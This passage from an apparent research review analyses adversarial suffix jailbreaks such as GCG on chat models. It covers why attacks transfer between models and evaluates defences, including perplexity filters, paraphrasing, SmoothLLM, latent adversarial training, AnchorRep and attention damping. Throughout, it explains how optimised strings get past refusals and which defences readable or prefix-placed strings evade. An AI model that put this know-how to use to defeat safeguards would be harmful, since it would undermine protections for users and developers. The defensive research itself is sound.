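They then gave every model 10,329 attack prompts and checked how well an attack's average score on one model predicted whether it would succeed on another. The prediction was good for every pair of very similar models, but sometimes good and sometimes poor for less similar pairs. So similar representations seem to be enough for the same attacks to stand out on both models, but that similarity isn't necessary.

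This result concerns which attacks transfer and doesn't measure how many do. Exactly the same prompts could be strongest on two models even if few prompts worked on either. The prompts also came from 33 strategies, including role play and translation, so the result isn't specific to optimised suffixes.

Wertheizer and colleagues did study GCG suffixes, with less favourable results. Among models of the same family, the correlation between similarity and transfer was 0.91. Between families it was −0.34, so transfer was slightly lower between more similar models. Three other measures of similarity gave the same reversal. They still attribute transfer to shared internal geometry, but if that were the main cause, similarity should help between families too. Models in the same family also tend to share training data and methods, which could produce the 0.91 correlation even if geometry were not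 responsible.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) gives a reason why text attacks might not need closely matched representations. When the researchers attacked some models by changing their internal activations directly, the attacks transferred only between models with closely aligned geometry. An activation pattern fitted to one model is meaningless in another that arranges its activations differently. But each model converts a text suffix into its own activations. That may also be why image attacks on chat models, though easy to find, often fail to transfer while some text attacks succeed.

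A narrower version of this explanation is that many models learn to refuse in a similar way, so a string that weakens the refusal signal in one should weaken it in others. Ball and colleagues' last column fits this, because suffix push also predicted which Llama 3.2 suffixes would work on Qwen. The missing test is whether the suffixes with the largest push on Llama 3.2 also have the largest push on Qwen.

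*Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* comes closer to testing whether models share a refusal mechanism. The researchers added a term to GCG's loss that targets the model's internal safety mechanism, and the success rate on Llama 3 rose from 2% to over 56%. The resulting suffixes also succeeded on other models, at rates of 86% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 36% on GPT-4 and 22% on GPT-4o. The decline from older to newer models suggests that any common refusal mechanism only partly explains transfer, or that newer models have additional safeguards.

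### Suffixes as learned features

Suffixes might be features that the model has learned, meaning that they reliably produce a familiar kind of reply. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Unleashing the Unseen* using only harmless text. They collected 1,000 requests and rewrote the replies as either poems or numbered points. They then optimised a suffix to produce each style and tried it on new requests.

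| | Llama 2 7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Poem suffix: harmless replies in the right style | 87.2% | 74.2% |
| Poem suffix: success on harmful requests | 0.0% | 66.8% |
| Numbered-points suffix: harmless replies in the right style | 86.8% | 88.6% |
| Numbered-points suffix: success on harmful requests | 67.8% | 88.3% |

On Llama 2, both suffixes controlled the style of harmless replies about equally well, but only the numbered-points suffix overcame refusals. A strong influence on style is therefore not enough to overcome a refusal. Perhaps a reply that has to begin with a numbered point is less likely to open with the usual words of a refusal, which would fit Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens. The Mistral results are harder to interpret because that model often complies even without a suffix.

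Conversely, the same researchers found that some suffixes optimised on harmful replies gave harmless replies a recognisable style. One made the model repeat itself, and another made it write health tips as a computer program. The style appeared in 54% to 63% of replies, depending on the suffix and the grader.

The experiments explain why one suffix works on many requests better than they explain why it works on other models. A suffix that makes a model answer in numbered points can work on any request. To transfer, it would need another model to associate the same tokens with the same style, but Zhao and colleagues optimised separate suffixes for each model in these tests. Readable fragments might help explain transfer. Zou and colleagues noticed that some of their suffixes contained phrases resembling instructions about how to begin the reply, and they had the impression that this happened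 more often when they optimised on several models and requests. A model that understands English could follow such a phrase without sharing the source model's quirks. Similarly, other models could use many of the harmless nonsense prompts that Melamed and colleagues had made on Vicuna.

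## Defences and what they show about the strings

A defence against optimised strings has to use some difference between them and ordinary text, so how well it works indicates how much the strings depend on that difference.

### Filtering out improbable text

A perplexity filter rejects any prompt that a language model finds too surprising, as GCG's suffixes usually are. For a prompt of $n$ tokens,

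$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\Big).$$

Suppose a model gives the words of "cup of hot tea" probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.4 (all numbers here are invented). Their product is 0.01, so the average negative log-probability is 4.61/4 = 1.15 and the perplexity is about 3. In the order "tea hot of cup", the words might have probabilities of 0.01, 0.002, 0.005 and 0.001, for a perplexity of about 316.

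A filter that averages perplexity over a whole prompt can miss a short suffix. If 30 ordinary tokens have a probability of 0.1 each and ten suffix tokens have 0.0001 each, the whole prompt has a perplexity of 56, so a filter with a threshold of 100 accepts it. A windowed filter scores short stretches separately and rejects the prompt, because the stretch containing the suffix has a perplexity of 10,000.

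In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tried both filters on GCG suffixes with five open chat models. They set each threshold just high enough to let through every unmodified AdvBench request. The windowed filter caught every prompt with a suffix, and the plain one missed at most 1% of them on any model. But the plain filter also rejected an average of 6.3% of ordinary instructions. The windowed filter rejected an average of 8.9%, with a range of 2.5% to 16% depending on the model.

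At such rates, if one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, the windowed filter would reject it along with about 89 harmless prompts. Jain and colleagues considered so many false alarms unacceptable for a filter used alone. *Against The Achilles' Heel*, a 2024 survey, describes another 2023 study that found the same problem and trained a classifier to reduce the false alarms.

Harmless text can also be improbable. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports that "This film is good" has a perplexity of about 137 for GPT-2, and that misspelling the last word as "goodd" raises it to 1,045. Google's report on protecting its Gemini models, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), warns that code, web addresses and mathematics may also set off a perplexity filter.

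Readable optimised strings can also get past the filter. Their tokens come from a language model's predictions, so they can have about the same perplexity as ordinary prompts, and a threshold low enough to reject them would reject many ordinary prompts too. In Google's tests, the filter worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable strings and poorly against one that produced readable ones.

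Adversarial strings don't have to be improbable, but GCG had trouble producing probable ones that worked. When Jain and colleagues made it lower the perplexity as well as the loss, its success rate fell as they gave perplexity more weight, and eventually dropped below the rate for requests with no suffix. Shorter suffixes did better. With ten tokens, 52% of the attacks succeeded and 32% got past the windowed filter, so at most 32% can have done both.

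### Disturbing the exact wording

Other defences change the prompt before the model processes it, to try to disrupt the suffix while preserving the request. One method uses a second model to paraphrase the prompt. Another, retokenisation, keeps the text the same but splits some of its tokens into smaller ones, such as "studying" into "study" and "ing".

Jain and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo to paraphrase. To retokenise, they randomly skipped 40% of the steps that normally join pieces of words into longer tokens. The table gives attack success rates:

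| | Request alone | With suffix | Suffix, paraphrased | Suffix, retokenised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 5% | 79% | 5% | 52% |
| Guanaco-7B | 31% | 96% | 33% | 52% |
| Alpaca-7B | 95% | 96% | 88% | not tested |
| Falcon-7B | 78% | 70% | not tested | 78% |

Paraphrasing almost completely cancelled the suffix's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which did the paraphrasing, rewrote the request and left the suffix out in most cases. Alpaca and Falcon comply with most harmful requests even without the suffix, so removing it can't help much. Alpaca improved slightly because GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful request and passed on its refusal instead.

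Paraphrasing reduced the quality of answers to ordinary instructions by about 10% on Vicuna and 15% on Guanaco. Occasionally, the paraphraser answered the instruction instead of rewriting it, and Vicuna's reply then thanked the user for the information. Retokenising lowered Vicuna's score on the same quality test from 54.4% to 47.6% and Guanaco's from 53.2% to 48.9%.

Retokenising also raised the rate at which Vicuna answered harmful requests that had no suffix, from 6% to 11%. Its refusal training had apparently covered requests split into tokens in the usual way, and worked less well when the same words were split differently. Jain and colleagues suggest that developers could retokenise some of the text used in refusal training.

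### Random changes and a vote

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, measured how fragile GCG's suffixes are by randomly changing characters in suffixes that worked on Vicuna and Llama 2. Changing 10% of the characters could bring the success rate below 1%, depending on how they made the changes. The rate at least halved at nearly every level of change they tried.

Changing a small share of characters can change a much larger share of tokens. If a token has four characters and each has a 10% chance of changing, the token has a $0.9^4$, or 66%, chance of staying the same. About a third of the tokens would therefore change, and Cherepanova and Zou found that altering a single token was enough to break most of their nonsense strings.

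SmoothLLM, the defence that Robey and colleagues built on this fragility, works as follows:

1. Make several copies of the prompt and change random characters in each one. The changes fall anywhere in the prompt, because the program doesn't know whether there is a suffix or where it is.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Have a judge decide whether each reply complies with a harmful request.
4. Take a majority vote, and return a randomly chosen reply from the winning side.

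With five copies, for example, the model might give four refusals and one harmful answer. Refusals are the majority, so the user gets one of the refusals.

If each copy independently defeats the attack with probability $\alpha$, and the number of copies $N$ is odd, the vote defeats it with probability

$$\sum_{t=(N+1)/2}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.8$, five copies raise the chance of stopping the attack from 80% to 94%, and eleven raise it to 99%. But with $\alpha = 0.4$, five copies lower it from 40% to 32%. Voting strengthens whichever outcome is already more likely, so it helps only when the random changes break the attack more than half the time. The changes are less likely to break a readable attack, since a model can usually understand a sentence with a few typing errors.

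Robey and colleagues report success rates near zero for optimised suffixes from GCG, AmpleGCG, and Andriushchenko and colleagues' random search. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) finds that random character changes give only moderate protection against PAIR, an attack in which a language model rewrites the request in ordinary English.

SmoothLLM can give ordinary users worse answers even when no copy produces a harmful reply, because it always returns a reply to a damaged prompt. If the user asks for 17 × 24 and a random change turns the 7 into a 9, the model may correctly answer the wrong question. Robey and colleagues call the loss of quality on four benchmarks modest but not negligible, while the paper on semantic smoothing calls the trade-off unfavourable and proposes changes that preserve the prompt's meaning. SmoothLLM also has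 to run the model once per copy. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) points out that defences that use a second language model to judge or paraphrase add a lot of computation, and that the second model may need defending too.

### Training on attacks

A developer can also change the model instead of the prompt. In adversarial training, the developer repeatedly attacks the model during training and teaches it to respond correctly anyway. This is common for image classifiers, where one attack may take only a few gradient steps, but it is much slower for chat models because finding a single GCG suffix can take hours.

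Jain and colleagues tried to avoid that computation by training on harmful requests and attacks that people had written. This further training lowered Alpaca-7B's compliance with plain harmful requests from 95% to 89%, but barely reduced the success rate of GCG's optimised attacks, from 96% to 95%.

Latent adversarial training makes attacks easier to compute. The developer uses small gradient steps to find a harmful change to the model's activations, instead of searching for tokens, and then trains the model to withstand it. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) looked for a version that needs less computation. They froze the model and trained only a small correction to its activations in one layer. The correction is low-rank, meaning it can change the activations in only a limited number of directions, here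 64. To find the harmful changes faster, they used a copy of the model with a quarter of its feed-forward units removed.

They tested this on language models adapted to classify text, with no chat models among them. The main task was to judge film reviews, and an attack succeeded if ten added tokens turned a correct judgement into a wrong one. The table gives GCG's success rates:

| | No defence | Training on GCG strings | Full latent training | Low-rank version |
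|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 58% | 2% | 15% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 99% | 35% | 10% | 26% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 97% | 19% | 14% | 33% |

The low-rank version needs about 30% less computation per training step than full latent training and trains at most 0.02% as many parameters as the model contains. It protects all three models less well, though accuracy on unmodified reviews stayed between 94% and 98%.

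GCG was also weaker here than in most studies. It ran for ten steps with 128 candidates each, or 1,280 in total, a two-hundredth of the number in Zou and colleagues' runs. A longer search was hardly necessary against the undefended classifiers, since trying up to 500 random ten-token strings was enough to change 73% to 98% of their correct judgements. Against a defended model, a longer search might find strings that this one missed.

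Corrections with more directions worked much better. On Llama 3.1 8B, GCG succeeded 94% of the time when the correction had four directions, 87% with 16, 56% with 32 and 15% with 64. In these classifiers, a suffix's effect seems too spread out for a correction in a few directions to undo. This doesn't contradict the finding that one direction controls refusal in some chat models, because these classifiers don't refuse anything.

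The correction also had to cover many token positions. On Pythia, GCG succeeded 61% of the time when the correction applied only to the last token and 26% when it applied to the last 20. He and colleagues explain this difference by proving that disturbances at earlier suffix tokens can still reach the last token through attention.

Training a model against changes to its activations is an imperfect substitute for training it on real strings. On a task with inputs of 12 to 20 tokens, GCG succeeded 88% of the time after full latent training, 52% after the low-rank version, and 4% after training on GCG strings.

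### Changing the model's representations

A developer may also want to defend against suffixes that transfer from other models, including models not yet released. Wertheizer and colleagues tried to do this without training on any attacks. Their method, AnchorRep, trains a small set of added weights so that the defended model represents harmful requests differently from how another model, the anchor, represents them. Other terms in the loss push the model towards refusing harmful requests and keep its ordinary behaviour close to the original. Training uses 30 harmful requests and takes 15 to 30 minutes on one graphics card.

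The researchers defended Llama 3 8B, Mistral-7B, Vicuna-7B, Qwen 1.5 14B and Phi-3 Medium, then tested each on 2,000 prompts with GCG suffixes from 20 source models. At most 1.1% of the transferred attacks succeeded on any defended model. Mistral had the largest drop in success rate, from 36% to about 1%. Before the defence, suffixes made for one request to Mistral also worked on unrelated requests about half the time. After the defence, this rate was 1.8%.

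The researchers checked the defended models' apparent failures by hand and decided that some weren't failures. Often the model had written a fluent reply that seemed to comply but contained nothing usable, such as a description of an invented device. Discounting such replies is reasonable, but if the undefended models' replies didn't get the same check, the comparison overstates the improvement.

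Refusals of harmless requests that sound harmful changed by between −7.7 and +6.2 percentage points. Existing defences that alter representations did more damage. One of them, Circuit Breakers, stopped every transferred attack on Llama 3 but turned 77% of the model's replies to harmless requests into gibberish. The model's refusals of those requests fell by 49 points, which would look like an improvement to anyone counting only refusals. Wertheizer and colleagues therefore propose also reporting the share of garbled replies.

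They interpret their results as evidence that suffixes transfer because models represent harmful requests in similar ways, but one of their own checks makes this doubtful. When they removed the part of the loss that separates Mistral from the anchor, none of the transferred attacks succeeded, but refusals of harmless requests rose by 32 points. The push towards refusal was enough to stop the attacks, and separating the representations mainly helped limit refusals of harmless requests.

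### Weakening the suffix's hold on attention

Ben-Tov and colleagues found that GCG's suffixes dominate what reaches the last template tokens, and they used this to build a defence that needs no training. Whenever the model processes a prompt, the defence ranks the contributions that attention carries from the user's message to those tokens by attention weight, and shrinks the top 1% to a tenth of their size. It doesn't need to know whether the message contains a suffix.

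They tested it on 1,500 prompts per model, chosen so that about 60% of the attacks worked beforehand.

| | Attack success before | Attack success after | Change on MMLU, a knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60.0% | 9.3% | −1.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% | 16.3% | −0.7 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 23.7% | −0.6 points |

The defence cut attack success by a factor of 2.5 to 6.4, although the paper's text gives up to 10. Scores on a test of general instructions fell by at most 2.2 points. Ordinary prompts evidently depend much less on these few strong contributions than GCG's suffixes do, which supports the earlier account of how the suffixes work.

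### Why old strings flatter a defence

All the suffixes in that test were made before the defence existed, by a search that selected them for working on an unprotected model. A low success rate with such strings shows that the defence stops most of what earlier searches found, but a new search against the protected model would look for strings that the defence misses.

Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of the suffixes that work on the original model also work on the defended one. A test that tries one old suffix per request then gives a success rate of 2%. If results are independent, someone who tries 100 of these suffixes on the defended model has a $1-0.98^{100}$, or 87%, chance of finding at least one that works. A search guided by the defended model's loss should do better.

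An adaptive test therefore runs the attack against the defended system. Attacks adapted to the defence generally recovered some of their success, though often not all of it. Wertheizer and colleagues tested AnchorRep by running five kinds of attack directly against each of the five defended models. The defence lowered the success rate in 21 of the 25 combinations and raised it in none. But an attack that adjusts embeddings, and so needs the weights, still succeeded 40% to 88% of the time on the two largest models. On Llama 3, an attack that rewords the request succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 50% without the defence. The rate of about 1% for transferred suffixes is weak evidence of how well the defence resists either of these attacks.

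An adaptive test can miss a defence's weaknesses if its search is poor. Jain and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that their filter might have held up only because text optimisers were poor, and that better ones could change the result. GCG already needed about 100,000 to a million times as much computation as an attack on an image classifier, so they argued that a defence is worth having if it greatly increases the computation the search needs, even if it doesn't stop every attack.

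### Tokens in front of the request

A test can also be too narrow if the strings appear in only one position. Nearly all GCG studies put the optimised tokens after the request. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) also optimised them as a prefix. They used 100 AdvBench requests on each of five models, and GPT-4 judged the replies.

| | Optimised and tested as a prefix | Optimised and tested as a suffix |
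|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 10% | 11% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60% | 45% |
| Mistral-7B | 71% | 94% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35% | 40% |
| Vicuna-7B | 83% | 91% |

Neither position is better on every model. Someone who tested only suffixes would underestimate the risk to Qwen by 15 points.

The researchers then tried each string in both positions and counted a success if either worked. Some of the increase comes from having a second try, but in one case the position clearly mattered. Suffixes made on Llama 2 worked on 24% of requests to Vicuna in their original position and on 73% when either position counted. Only the front position worked for the extra 49% of requests, so the strings succeeded there at least twice as often as in the position they were optimised for. The study's tables include no control with random tokens in front, so Vicuna's weak refusals may explain part of this.

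Prefixes may also work differently inside the model. Eddoubi and colleagues found that in most layers, attention from the reply's tokens stayed mainly on the request even when a prefix attack succeeded. This doesn't directly conflict with Ben-Tov and colleagues' result for suffixes, because they measured attention at the template tokens. A defence built on the attention pattern of suffixes still needs a separate test on prefixes.

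He and colleagues did make such a comparison for their film-review classifier. On the undefended Pythia model, GCG succeeded 97% of the time with tokens at the end, 58% with tokens near the end and 26% with tokens at the front. With the low-rank correction, the rates were 26%, 34% and 24%, so the defence hardly helped against prefixes. The model classifies the review at the last token, which may be why tokens close to the end had the most influence.

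### Several safeguards at once

A company can combine a filter, refusal training and a check on the model's reply. Google's perplexity results show that a filter can catch unreadable strings in material an assistant retrieves, such as an email. They also suggest that the filter might need little extra computation, since the model calculates token probabilities anyway. But the results cover only one filter, so they don't show how often an optimised string would get past a complete product.

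Testing defences separately doesn't show how well they work together. Suppose a filter stops 90% of attacks and refusal training, tested alone, also stops 90% (invented figures). Then 1% of attacks get past both if the two fail independently, but 10% do if the same attacks defeat both. Readable strings could bring the rate closer to 10%, because the filter tends to miss them whether or not the model refuses. Measuring the combined rate would require running the search against the whole system and reporting how many tries each success took.

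Combining defences can reduce the harm to ordinary users. Jain and colleagues suggested paraphrasing only the prompts that a perplexity filter flags. If the filter flags 9% of ordinary prompts and paraphrasing lowers answer quality by 10%, the average loss across ordinary prompts is about 0.9%. But the loss would fall mostly on people who write unusual text, such as code or mathematics, where a paraphrase is especially likely to change something important.
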